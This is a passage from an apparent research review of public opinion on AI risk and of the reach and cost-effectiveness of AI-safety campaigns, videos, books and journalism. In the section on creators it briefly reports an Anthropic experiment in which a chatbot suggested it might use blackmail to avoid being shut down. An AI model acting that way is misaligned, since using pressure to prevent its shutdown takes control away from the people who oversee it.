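Salience may have grown meanwhile. In American polling from around April 2026, AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues, but it had risen more than any other over the past year and had passed guns, climate change and abortion, according to Gizmodo's *Americans recognize AI as a wealth inequality machine, pollsters find*. The head of CeSIA says in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* that top-of-mind salience is low but climbing fast. He also says that prompted concern is rising, but Pew's figures since 2023 don't support this. Gallup's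 open question hasn't shown a rise in salience, although a rise from such a low base would be easy to miss.

### Which harms people put first

In October 2026 ABC News, the *Washington Post* and the polling firm Ipsos asked Americans how much risk the growth of AI carries. The shares who saw a high risk, from The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, were:

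- 73% for AI hacking secure computer systems
- 65% for the elimination of many jobs
- 62% for people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI
- 54% for greater economic inequality
- 33% for human extinction.

Extinction came well behind the other harms, but a third of the population is a large share for a view that many experts consider extreme. About as many people (34%) saw a big chance of AI making everyday tasks easier.

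*What concerns people about AI?*, by Travis M., describes an October 2025 study in which Clearer Thinking asked Americans about 16 worries. A reader's comment on the forum version, *What concerns people about AI*, lists the highest average ratings as 3.2 for deepfakes, 3.11 for scams, 3.05 for surveillance, 2.8 for jobs and 2.74 for the concentration of power. Neighbouring items were too close to tell apart statistically. The commenter would reverse the order, arguing that scams hurt many people a little while mass unemployment could hurt nearly everyone a lot.

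Loss of control draws much more concern when a pollster asks what the government should do. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 points (AP-NORC, 2026). Eight in ten thought the government should prioritise keeping AI under human control, and as many said the same about protecting workers (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Only about half felt as strongly about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

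Extinction trails jobs by 32 points in one poll, while human control and jobs are level in the other. People can want the government to guard against something they think unlikely, as they do with nuclear accidents. Few people would oppose "human control" as a phrase, also, and some who support it may be thinking of a person checking a medical diagnosis.

For *Will AI harm humans?*, CBS News polled 2,051 adults on 16–18 September and found that most worried AI models would act on their own to harm people. Even more of them worried that people would use AI to harm others. Very few wanted to stop AI completely, because most thought the United States must develop it faster than China and many hoped for medical discoveries. Respondents preferred to slow it down. PauseAI demands a halt until AI is safe, which falls between stopping and slowing down, and people might back or reject this demand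 depending on how a campaigner phrased it.

The order is similar in Sweden. The think tank Futurion and the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that tries to make the public care about AI, surveyed Swedes together. Futurion (2026) reports that Swedes were most pessimistic about AI's effect on disinformation and unemployment, and that health care was one of the few areas where they expected it to help. They were more pessimistic overall than people in the five countries that Seismic had surveyed the year before. Concern is lower in many of 24 other countries than in the United States, according to Faverio and Kikuchi's *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*, so American results are a poor guide to the rest of the world.

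### Party, age, sex and education

Pew has asked supporters of both American parties since 2021 whether they are more concerned or more excited about AI, which is a useful check on the fear that campaigning will make the issue partisan. Republicans used to be more concerned than Democrats, but by June 2025 the parties were level. Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) reports that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited.

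Polls from autumn 2026 suggest that Democrats have since become more worried about AI than Republicans. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, including about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans. In the Ipsos poll, 40% of Democrats saw a high risk of extinction, against 24% of Republicans. These questions differ from Pew's, so the results don't prove a trend, and CBS found that views didn't closely follow party. Still, gaps of 16 to 25 points are large enough to take seriously. Campaigners may have done little to cause them, since President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax" and voters often follow their party's leaders.

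Young adults have changed their minds most. The share of Americans under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31% in 2021 to 55% in 2026, while the share who were more excited fell from 25% to 11%, according to TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life*. In the Ipsos poll, 65% of people under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. Worry about losing work to AI has also grown, according to Pew Research Center, and people starting their careers have the most reason to worry.

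The clearest figure on sex differences comes from Seismic Foundation's announcement of *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), its survey in the United States and Europe. The group states that women are 2.2 times more concerned than men. It gives no percentages, so the ratio could describe a large difference on one question or summarize many questions. Swedish women were also more pessimistic than Swedish men, which supports the direction of the difference but not its size.

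Education is harder to separate from income and occupation. Seismic found more concern among people on lower incomes, but one of the most worried groups it identified is mostly highly educated office workers who fear for their jobs. Campaigners who assumed that worry falls steadily with education would overlook this group.

### Testing whether extinction warnings distract people

Critics of the extinction message often say it draws attention away from harms AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They preregistered their hypotheses, so they couldn't change them to fit the results.

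The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening paragraphs in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in content but not in tone. One group read five texts about existential risk, another read five about immediate harms, and a third read five about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. All four groups then rated AI's capabilities, how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

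The first study, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. The table gives the average effect of reading about existential risk, in points on the rating scale. "Unclear" marks results that weren't statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. With 69 hypotheses and the usual 5% threshold, three or four would look significant by chance even if none were true.

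| What readers rated | Scale | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | | +0.12 (unclear) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | | +0.36 (unclear) | +0.07 (unclear) |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | | −0.42 (unclear) | +0.11 (unclear) |

An effect of 0.25 on a five-point scale is equivalent to one reader in four moving up one point and the others not moving, which is respectable for five short news items. On a ten-point version of the same question, the effect was 0.31 but was no longer significant after the adjustment.

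The −0.42 is the only sign of distraction, and it narrowly missed significance. It didn't reappear in the larger third study, whose published result (+0.11, *P* = 0.45) implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4. A large distraction effect therefore looks unlikely, though a small one remains possible.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the study as support for the broader view that concern about one danger of AI tends to increase concern about others. The first study's +0.18 fits that view, but the third study only weakly supports it. Emma Hoes herself made a weaker claim, telling the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks doesn't automatically make people less alert to present ones.

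People rated existential harm as less likely than immediate harm, but about equal in impact if it did happen. Taken literally, this means they consider human extinction roughly as bad as biased software. They may have given every harm a high score. Or they may not have pictured what extinction would involve, in which case a campaign that only raises its perceived probability would fail to convey how bad it would be.

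The experiments measured participants' opinions in the same sitting in which they read the headlines, so they can't show whether the effect lasted until the next day. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants about a petition for responsible AI development, but their main results concern beliefs. They didn't measure whether anyone came to rank AI above the economy.

### Seismic's case for jobs and children

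The Seismic Foundation concludes that campaigners should mostly stop leading with extinction. Its evidence includes a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. About 60% worried about AI replacing human relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Among parents, 52% would worry if their child became friends with an AI. Respondents ranked AI itself as a lesser problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

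Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, build on these results. They argue that most people see AI as part of a wider set of pressures that make life less secure, so a campaign should approach them through a pressure they already feel.

To find audiences, Seismic asked everyone to place themselves between opposing statements on 15 questions. It used a statistical method to combine related answers, then sorted people into 20 clusters and picked five that combined worry about AI with a tendency to take political action. The announcement calls them Tech-Positive Urbanites, Globalist Guardians, Anxious Alarmists, Diverse Dreamers and Stressed Strivers. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend starting with two:

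- **Tech-Positive Urbanites**, about 20.2 million people in the five countries, use AI a lot and protest more than average. They are twice as likely as others to think AI could soon do almost everything in their job.
- **World Guardians** (the Globalist Guardians under another name), about 31.2 million people, are older and more affluent. They feel fairly safe in their own jobs but worry about future generations, and 60% of them think there is too little regulation of AI.

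These profiles could help a campaign decide where to advertise. But they describe people who already worry and take part in politics, and they don't show that any message would make these people do more.

Trippenbach and colleagues wrote 18 messages, three each on children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction, and tested them on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the messages and picked the most and least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling, makes people choose between messages, so they can't rate all of them highly.

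Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. All three messages about children did about equally well, which suggests that the choice of message matters little within that theme. Existential risk came last overall. In the detailed results it was worst or second worst in most demographic groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the abstract says it did worst in every group. Messages about inequality did best among those aged 25 to 34, and people over 65 responded most to messages about children and jobs.

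Mental health scored poorly, mostly because of one message in which a speaker says that AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average was about zero, because people picked the other two as best and worst about equally often. With only three messages per theme, one unpopular message can greatly lower the average. Poorly written messages could also have lowered the score for existential risk, though it would have taken more than one.

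The bigger limitation is that the method only compares messages with each other. If the jobs message would persuade 5.1% of people to sign a petition and each of the others would persuade 5%, jobs could still win easily by being slightly more compelling in every comparison. The test had no group that saw no message, so it can't show that a warning about extinction has no effect, and Hoes and Gilardi found that such warnings do change beliefs. Participants also didn't have to sign a petition or write to a politician. Seismic's own focus groups give a reason for caution about the jobs message, since people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected them with political action and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

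Trippenbach and colleagues also give psychological reasons why it should be hard to persuade people about the risk of extinction. People defend themselves against reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers that have no link to their own experience. The 1983 television film *The Day After* did change attitudes, but it was about nuclear war, which the researchers say wasn't abstract to people who had seen pictures of Hiroshima or lived through the Second World War.

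They admit that nobody has shown these mechanisms at work on AI specifically. The later polls don't fit part of the theory well, because people who avoid reminders of death should be unlikely to tell pollsters that AI will probably kill everyone, yet many do. But most of those people then carry on as before, which might be a form of avoidance.

### What ten minutes on a doorstep achieves

Canvassers can also talk to people one at a time. In deep canvassing, they ask about a person's own experiences and listen to the answers instead of reciting a script. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* cites a shift of 0.08 standard deviations from ten-minute doorstep conversations. That figure comes from a study of deep canvassing by the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, in which the conversations were not about AI.

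A standard deviation measures how far people's attitudes typically lie from the average. If attitudes follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.08 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the population to ahead of about 53% of it. The same shift in everyone would raise support for a policy from 50% to about 53%, or from 20% to about 22%.

So 100 conversations would produce roughly three new supporters in the first case. That would take nearly 17 hours of talking, or more than five hours per supporter, not counting time spent walking and knocking on unanswered doors. The head of CeSIA describes the effect as moving somebody from "somewhat opposed" to "slightly less opposed". He also says that brief contact from election campaigns has almost no effect on how people vote.

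In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, five news items moved beliefs by about 0.25 standard deviations, three times as much as a conversation, if we assume that ratings on their five-point scale had a standard deviation of about one point. This doesn't show that headlines persuade people better than conversations do, because an answer that someone gives a minute later, about a subject they have hardly considered, is much easier to change than an attitude they have held for years.

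The greater difficulty for canvassing on AI is that few people are left to persuade. If eight in ten Americans already want the government to keep AI under human control, most of the people a canvasser meets will agree but worry more about other things. An attitude score doesn't measure whether a conversation makes them rank AI higher or write to their representative, which would be more useful to know.

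### Naming extinction or starting elsewhere

Campaigners disagree about what to tell these people. Some, including the head of CeSIA, want to name extinction plainly, because a risk that nobody mentions will be hard to reduce. Seismic would start with jobs and children. Several of BlueDot Impact's interviewees wanted a hopeful message instead, in which safety lets Britain enjoy the benefits of AI. They thought that constant talk of doom makes people feel helpless, and that politicians would rather promise to lead the world in safe AI than to prevent human extinction. They also advised against jargon such as "catastrophic risks" and "artificial superintelligence".

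Seismic's approach depends on what it calls spillover. A scandal over chatbots and teenage suicide could lead to compulsory testing before release, independent audits and legal liability for developers, and a government could later use the same powers against more dangerous systems. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that governments might stop at age limits for chatbots, which would calm the public without making powerful AI safer. The G7 recently focused on child safety at a meeting whose declaration left out loss of control, which suggests that the worry is realistic.

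Polls support Seismic in one respect. If a quarter of American voters already think extinction is likely and still rank other issues higher, convincing another 10% probably won't change politics much.

But a movement doesn't need the average voter's support. If a plain message persuaded one in a hundred of the quarter who expect extinction to write to their representative, a congressional district with 500,000 registered voters would produce 1,250 letters, which any office would notice. The figures are invented, but they show how a message that most people find unappealing, and that Seismic's test would have ranked last, can still recruit more activists than one that everybody mildly likes.

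A group that talks about children while mainly fearing extinction may look manipulative when people find out. Jason Green-Lowe gave a similar warning about think tanks that hide their concerns from politicians. The danger is smaller for a group that cares about both. Since Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that extinction warnings reduce other worries, a campaign could start with jobs and say in the next sentence that its members fear worse outcomes.

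A direct comparison would be fairly cheap. Researchers could randomly assign people to read about extinction, jobs, a hopeful future or a topic unrelated to AI, and ask them three months later to name their top two issues. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between any two groups when 6% of one and 8% of the other name AI, they would need about 2,550 people in each group, or around 10,000 in all, slightly fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited. They could also include a link to write to a representative and count how many people used it.

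The hopeful message, which presents safety as the way to obtain AI's benefits, has the least evidence behind it. Hoes and Gilardi's positive headlines described the benefits but didn't link them to safety in this way, and Seismic's 18 messages didn't include the theme. CBS found that people want to contain AI without giving up its medical discoveries, which suggests that such a message would be popular. It might not bring anyone to a march, though, since people who feel hopeful may also feel that they can leave the problem to others.

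## Video, books, film and journalism

In September 2025, Austin Chen and Marcus Abramovitch published *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers*, which is, as far as they know, the first public estimate of how much attention AI safety videos get per dollar. They borrowed their approach from GiveWell, which compares how much good different charities do per dollar. Both have a stake in the subject. Chen works at Manifund, a funding site where AI safety videos are among the most popular projects, and Abramovitch chooses some of its grants.

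### How Chen and Abramovitch counted attention

Their unit is the viewer-minute (one minute of a video watched by one person), adjusted for quality. A channel's score is

views × length × share watched × *Qa* × *Qf* × *Qm* ÷ cost in dollars.

Abramovitch wrote a program that fetched the views and length of every video on a channel. Based on conversations with creators, he assumed that people watch a third of each video on average, but he used a creator's own figures when he could get them. He counted equipment, editing and the creator's time as costs. He valued that time at a market salary even if nobody paid it, so that a channel wouldn't look cheap just because its creator worked for free.

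Abramovitch then subtracted advertising and sponsorship income from costs, which can distort the score. The Cognitive Revolution, an interview podcast, cost about $750,000 over two years and earned $500,000, so he divided by $250,000, which tripled its score. A podcast that broke even would have an infinite score, however few people it reached. He admits that The Cognitive Revolution "somewhat breaks" his formulas.

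The three *Q*s are personal judgements:

- *Qa* rates the audience. A random person anywhere in the world counts as 1, most audiences get between 1 and 10, and an audience of just the US president might get a billion.
- *Qf* rates how well the video gets an important message across, compared with an average minute of Robert Miles's videos.
- *Qm* runs from −1 to 1 and rates how closely the message matches what the person doing the rating wants to spread.

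A reader of the forum version, *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, applied the method to *Writing Doom*, Suzy Shepherd's 27-minute film about superintelligence, which had 507,000 views. If people watched a third of it on average, the total is 4,563,000 viewer-minutes (507,000 × 27 × ⅓). If the $20,000 prize it won is used as an estimate of its cost, the film got 228 viewer-minutes per dollar before any adjustment for quality.

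Neither assumption is very secure. Michaël Trazzi, who makes videos and podcasts about AI safety, reported that viewers watched an average of only 12% of his most popular podcasts. If the same were true of *Writing Doom*, it would have got 82 viewer-minutes per dollar. He also thought Shepherd had spent less than $20,000 in cash, but that the cost would be higher if it included her time.

### Why the ranking depends on the weights

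Chen and Abramovitch concluded that good channels get 150 to 300 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar. The Cognitive Revolution and Drew Spartz's AI Species did especially well, as did well-produced videos of 5 to 30 minutes. Long podcasts and short clips did worse.

Another reader, Michael Dickens, used the same data to rank the channels by views per dollar, without counting minutes or quality. These are some of his results:

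| Channel | What it makes | Cost counted | Views per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trazzi's TikTok | Clips from interviews | $24,000 | 217 |
| AI in Context | A film about one scenario for AI | $126,000 | 36 |
| AI Species | Explainers and stories | $200,000 | 35 |
| The Cognitive Revolution | Interviews | $250,000 after income | 23 |
| Robert Miles | Technical explainers | $1 million | 7 |
| Rational Animations | Animated explainers | $4.4 million | 5 |

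Trazzi's short clips come first by a wide margin in this ranking, although the original study put them near 18 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. Trazzi complained that Abramovitch had underestimated his viewing time about tenfold. By Trazzi's count, people had watched 4.15 million minutes, which works out to 160 viewer-minutes per dollar at Abramovitch's cost figure of $26,000. Miles had an estimated 31.6 million minutes for $1 million, or about 32 per dollar.

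Before weighting, Trazzi's clips scored five times as high as Miles's videos. But the study gave Miles a total weight of 12 and the clips 0.1, which brings the scores to about 379 for Miles and 16 for Trazzi. The clips would rank higher only if a minute of them were worth more than a fifth of a minute of Miles's videos. Trazzi's own estimates were below that. He first gave his clips a weight of 2, then halved it after another reader doubted that people scrolling through TikTok take much in. At a weight of 1, the clips score 160, still well behind Miles.

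Miles's weight of 12 came largely from an informal survey. Abramovitch asked about 50 people, mostly at gatherings in San Francisco, to name AI safety YouTubers, and everybody named Miles first. Three said they worked in AI safety because of him. Abramovitch accepts that the sample leaned towards San Francisco and AI safety, but thinks technically minded young people are the right audience. That makes sense if the purpose is to recruit researchers. But a campaign that wants politicians to fear losing votes should value reaching a nurse as much as reaching a computer science student, which removes much of Miles's advantage.

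The unweighted data are also uncertain. Miles reported 46.4 million viewer-minutes on his own channel and estimated another 97.3 million from videos he presented on Computerphile, a larger channel. He thought he had received only about $300,000. These figures give 479 viewer-minutes per dollar, 15 times the original estimate, but they exclude Computerphile's costs. Chen also said the $1 million was meant to include the value of the years when Miles funded himself.

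The study also credited the Future of Life Institute's podcast with 17 million views for $500,000. Trazzi found that this figure covered the institute's whole channel, and that most of the views came from three videos about autonomous weapons and nuclear war. The podcast had about one million views, which lowers its score from 34 views per dollar to 2.

Paid promotion can also distort the formula's results. Abramovitch estimated that YouTube charges about 3 cents to show somebody a video for 15 seconds, or roughly 8 viewer-minutes per dollar. If a one-hour podcast bought all its views this way, and he assumed that each viewer watched a third of it, the podcast would seem to get 20 minutes for 3 cents, or 667 minutes per dollar. Some podcasts in the study had very few likes, so Trazzi suspected that they had bought many of their views. Abramovitch replied that advertising counts as a cost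 like any other. This is a good answer for channels that sent him their real viewing times, but not for the others.

Differences of two or three times between channels therefore mean little. The result for Rational Animations, which spent more than all the other channels combined, is clearer because it came eighth with or without the quality weights. Even for this channel, the study measures average results so far, while a donor would want to know what the next dollar would achieve. The study also includes only channels that survived. If nine out of ten new channels fail, funding beginners costs far more per viewer-minute than the scores suggest.

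### Whether minutes lead to anything

Dickens thinks the hundredth minute somebody watches matters far less than the first, and suggested using the logarithm of the minutes rather than the minutes themselves. If that is right, an hour is worth only about six times as much as two minutes (ln 60 ÷ ln 2 ≈ 5.9), not the 30 times that Abramovitch's formula assumes, and the study greatly overrates long videos. Another reader would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than four million watch for an hour. Abramovitch wasn't sure about that choice, but would prefer five or six million hour-long viewers to the 100 million. His answer implies that an hour is worth roughly 17 to 25 times as much as two minutes, which is not far below his formula's 30.

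Advertising payments provide a rough independent check. Spartz said he earned about $7 per thousand views on a 40-minute video and $4 on a ten-minute one, so a video four times as long earned 1.75 times as much per view, which favours Dickens. But Spartz also said that very short videos earn creators 10 to 100 times less per view than long ones, because short clips rarely get people to do anything, and this favours Abramovitch.

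The most direct evidence on whether videos get viewers to act comes from Siliconversations, a small channel that made a video about emailing politicians with a tool from ControlAI. According to Trazzi, the video led to about 2,000 emails from 80,000 views, or one email for every 40 views. After talking to people at ControlAI, he also reported that its collaboration with Rational Animations, a much larger channel, led to far fewer emails. He thinks this is because the entire Siliconversations video was about sending the email. He would therefore score a channel by how many viewers take the action its videos promote.

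Abramovitch agrees that the real goal is action, such as protests, letters or a change of career, and calls viewer-minutes an imperfect proxy for it. He says people often change careers only after one to three years of exposure. If so, counting emails in the first week would undervalue a channel like Miles's, though it would be a fair measure for a campaign that aims to generate emails.

AI in Context, the YouTube channel of 80,000 Hours, has published unusually full accounts. In December 2025, in a retrospective on the channel's first two videos, its team gave these figures:

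| | *AI 2027* video | *MechaHitler* video |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A scenario in which AI soon becomes superhuman | A malfunction of the chatbot Grok |
| Cost, including staff time | About $160,000 | About $174,000 |
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| New subscribers | About 197,000 | About 50,000 |

That is about 525 viewer-minutes per dollar for the first video and 145 for the second. The team had expected the first to get 15,000 to 50,000 views, so a donor shouldn't expect another video to do as well. Its success was partly luck with the subject, because other channels' videos about the same scenario also did unusually well.

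The team doesn't know whether the videos changed anyone's behaviour. It guesses that an hour of viewing is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website. An hour of viewing cost 11 cents, so the equivalent of an hour's reading cost between 33 cents and $33. The team considers even $33 good value compared with some of its other programmes. It said it wanted viewers to act on what they had learned but wasn't sure what they should do, which is a bigger problem for a campaign than for a careers charity. For its next video, it put more effort into making the next steps clear.

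### Who was watching by 2026

The audience kept growing. When AI in Context announced its third major video in 2026, it reported that the first had passed 10 million views and the second 3 million. Its video team had four permanent staff in March, according to 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* (2026). AI Species had more than 300,000 subscribers by April, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). *Subscriber count graphs of popular youtubers on ASI risk* (2026) puts Lethal Intelligence, a smaller channel, at 162,000 in March.

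Videos in languages other than English can also reach large audiences. *What's going on in video in AI Safety these days* mentions a French video, made with advice from the think tank CeSIA, that had nearly five million views. A commenter there suggests it may have reached more than 10% of French adults. That estimate is too high, because France has over 50 million adults, some people watch a video twice, and many French speakers live outside France.

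Views and subscriber counts don't show who the viewers are. Trazzi published figures showing that 33% of his TikTok viewers were in the United States, 88% were over 25 and 61% were over 35, which is older than most people would expect on TikTok. Janet Oganah, who was born in Kenya and talks about AI and work under the name JatGPT, told The Inquirer that about 70% of her audience are women, with followers in the United States, Britain and East Africa. In the Seismic Foundation's survey, women worry more about AI than men do, so a campaign might learn a good deal from creators like her. AI in Context said it had no good data on who watches its videos.

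Existential risk is still a small part of what people see about AI. Free Systems' *Memes > Doom* covered about 25,000 YouTube and TikTok videos from 2026, with more than two billion views in total, and used language models to sort them by attitude and topic. Videos that embraced AI outnumbered critical ones by about three to one. Weighted by views, 22% of the critical videos were about the theft of creative work, 19% about deepfakes and misinformation, 13% about jobs and 8% about existential risk.

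If the three-to-one ratio also holds for views, existential risk got about 2% of them, or some 40 million. That is only about three times as many as the first two AI in Context videos have had, which suggests that a few well-funded channels can substantially increase how often people come across the subject. But the researchers searched for keywords, so they missed videos that used other words. They also counted AI-made memes as embracing AI, even when a meme, such as a dancing panda, made no argument about it. Among videos that discuss AI, the share about existential risk is probably higher than 2%.

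### Videos that campaign groups pay for

ControlAI's own YouTube videos got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and the first months of 2026. A video it paid another channel to make in 2025 got 1.6 million, and an episode it sponsored of the popular science programme SciShow got 1.8 million, according to The Inquirer. Paying established creators lets the campaign group reach people who already trust them, without the slow work of building its own audience.

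It isn't clear what ControlAI paid for these videos, but Petr Lebedev's fundraising page, *AI Safety YouTube channel*, gives some idea of prices. It lists $120,000 from BlueDot Impact for three videos promoting its courses, or $40,000 each. If ControlAI paid $40,000 for its video with 1.6 million views, each view cost 2.5 cents. That is slightly less than Abramovitch's price for a 15-second advertisement, and people who choose a video usually watch for longer.

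A sponsor also gives up some control over the message. Hank Green, who presents videos for SciShow's large audience, said he took several views of AI seriously but leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us. Viewers may trust him more because he isn't a campaigner, but they may also come away less worried than ControlAI would like. View counts don't measure either effect.

Creators also have to compete for clicks. Spartz told an audience of other creators that one of his videos had flopped at first. It covered an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might use blackmail to avoid being shut down. He then found a detail in Anthropic's paper that let him replace "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, and the video got 10 million views. The new title had some basis in the research, but a movement that depends on being trusted in an emergency should worry about the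 incentive to choose more alarming titles. Lebedev warns of a related risk on his own page, saying that chasing viewers dilutes the seriousness that made his channel worth funding.

Opponents have noticed this funding. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit that promotes fairness and accountability in AI, thinks the money on both sides has polarised the field and drawn policymakers' attention away from civil rights. A sponsored video may do more harm if viewers later learn of the sponsorship from an opponent than if the video names its sponsor at the start.

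Some of this audience later takes part in politics. ControlAI's mailing list has more than 200,000 subscribers, about a quarter of them in Britain, and the British subscribers have sent over 10,000 emails, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. That is about one email for every five British subscribers, although some probably sent several. Nobody outside ControlAI can tell how many people joined the list because of a video, but ControlAI could find out by giving each video its own link.

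### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

MIRI called Yudkowsky and Soares's book its "major attempt to warn the policy world and the general public about AI". On 16 September 2025, the day the book came out, MIRI published questions for reading groups and offered the groups help, possibly including free copies.

The publisher describes the book as an instant *New York Times* bestseller on a page at The Nile, a bookshop, which lists the paperback's release date as 17 September 2026. A place on the list doesn't show how many copies a book sold. It reportedly had about 5,000 pre-orders at one point before publication, but total sales and the cost of promoting it aren't publicly clear.

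Even if the book sold well, people would spend much less time reading it than they spend watching a successful video. If 100,000 people each read it for five hours (both figures are invented), that would be 30 million minutes, about a third of the time people spent on the first AI in Context video in its first few months. But reading takes more effort than watching, so Abramovitch plans to weight books more heavily. A book also gives reviewers, interviewers and politicians something to discuss.

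The reception was mixed. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, recommended the book, as did Jon Wolfsthal, who worked on arms control in the White House. Clara Collier criticised it in *Asterisk* magazine. Scott Alexander, in his review on *Astral Codex Ten*, describes a disagreement about tactics. People who favour gradual measures think a moderate tone keeps academics, companies and officials willing to listen, while MIRI thinks the public is tired of cautious language and might respond to a blunt case. He points out that each side sincerely believes its message and also thinks it is better publicity.

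The book's argument has since appeared in other media. AI in Context's third major video was about the book. It drew on five hours of interviews with Soares and put the argument to Congressman Bill Foster and to Dean Ball. Some viewers liked the video but thought it might be too technical for a general audience, and one asked whether the team had tested it on such an audience. Green has interviewed one of the book's authors on his own channel, without a sponsor.

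Some of the attention has been unwelcome. In 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. A blog account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about the book, and Chris Lehane of OpenAI blamed the attack on inflammatory talk by "doomers". One person's post is very weak evidence of how the book affects its readers, but people who want to discredit the movement can still use it.

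Evidence on readers' beliefs is scarce, but a survey at a talk about the book provides some. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people before and after a Harvard event that March, asking them to estimate the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Of roughly 180 people there, 89 answered both surveys.

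| How much people had heard about the risk before | Number | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The average estimate rose by only 6 points, and most people (61%) gave the same answer both times. The median rose more, from 50% to 70%, because people chose between seven ranges, so it could move only in jumps.

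Newcomers changed their minds most, which is encouraging for public education, although 15 people are too few to measure the size of the change. The 20% of experts who became less worried were only two people. The survey also shows how hard it is for an event like this to reach newcomers. Before anybody spoke, only one of the 89 had heard nothing about the subject, and 93% agreed that reducing extinction risk should be a global priority. The average estimate was already above 50%.

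Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the study. He and Kestin acknowledge that people who had just heard the talk may have felt pressure to report more worry, even in an anonymous survey. They surveyed people again straight after the event, so nobody knows whether the change lasted. A follow-up three months later that also asked whether people had done anything would be more useful to campaigners than another event with the same design.

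### Films and paid advertising

The best-known recent documentary on the subject is *The AI Doc*. Its trailer had 5.8 million views on YouTube by April 2026, but that is weak evidence of how many people saw the film, and weaker evidence of what they did afterwards. The trailer features Jeffrey Ladish, who left Anthropic and founded Palisade Research. He also appeared in a popular video with Senator Bernie Sanders, so the audiences of the two productions probably overlap.

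Campaigners for animals have been making documentaries for much longer than campaigners on AI risk, without finding out whether the films work. A commenter from Animal Charity Evaluators, which assesses animal charities, told the AI in Context team that some funders want more such films, but that there is no clear evidence they are a cost-effective way to help animals. The commenter cautioned that the same may not be true of films about AI.

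Short films are cheaper to produce and test. If *Writing Doom* cost about $20,000, a donor could have funded eight films like it for the price of the *AI 2027* video. Most of them would probably have had far fewer viewers, since *Writing Doom* won a competition.

Paid advertising is more predictable than any of this, but it seems expensive per minute. YouTube advertisements buy about 8 viewer-minutes per dollar, so $100,000 buys about 800,000 minutes. At the rate achieved by the *MechaHitler* video, the less successful of the two, the same money would buy about 14 million. Abramovitch also calculated the rate for a 30-second advertisement during the 2025 Super Bowl, which cost about $8 million and reached 120 million Americans. It was again about 8 viewer-minutes per dollar.

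These prices don't include making the advertisement. People who see an advertisement haven't chosen to watch it, so they probably pay less attention. But the main argument for advertising is that it reaches people who would never click on a video about AI, which matters if a campaign wants ordinary voters to give the subject higher priority.

The Future of Life Institute has put much of its recent media effort into creators. It started a digital media accelerator in 2025 and had funded 30 projects by April 2026, including $35,000 for Lebedev. According to its application form, the accelerator plans to spend $100,000 a month, a rate of $1.2 million a year, which is more than twice what PauseAI's international federation has spent since 2023. Short clips can build up views quickly. In *Grow an AI safety TikTok channel to reach tens of millions*, Trazzi, who had separate funding through Manifund,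 reported 2.4 million views in two weeks of August and September 2025, split evenly between YouTube and TikTok, but only 18,000 followers on TikTok.

### Journalism

In a comment on the video study, the founder of the Existential Risk Observatory used the group's before-and-after surveys to estimate the effect of ordinary news coverage. On average, 22% of people newly accepted that AI is an existential risk and did not change back, which the group counts as conversion. From this he estimates that the group's media work has converted about 1.8 million people, and that it gets 254 minutes of reading per dollar, similar to a good video channel before quality adjustments.

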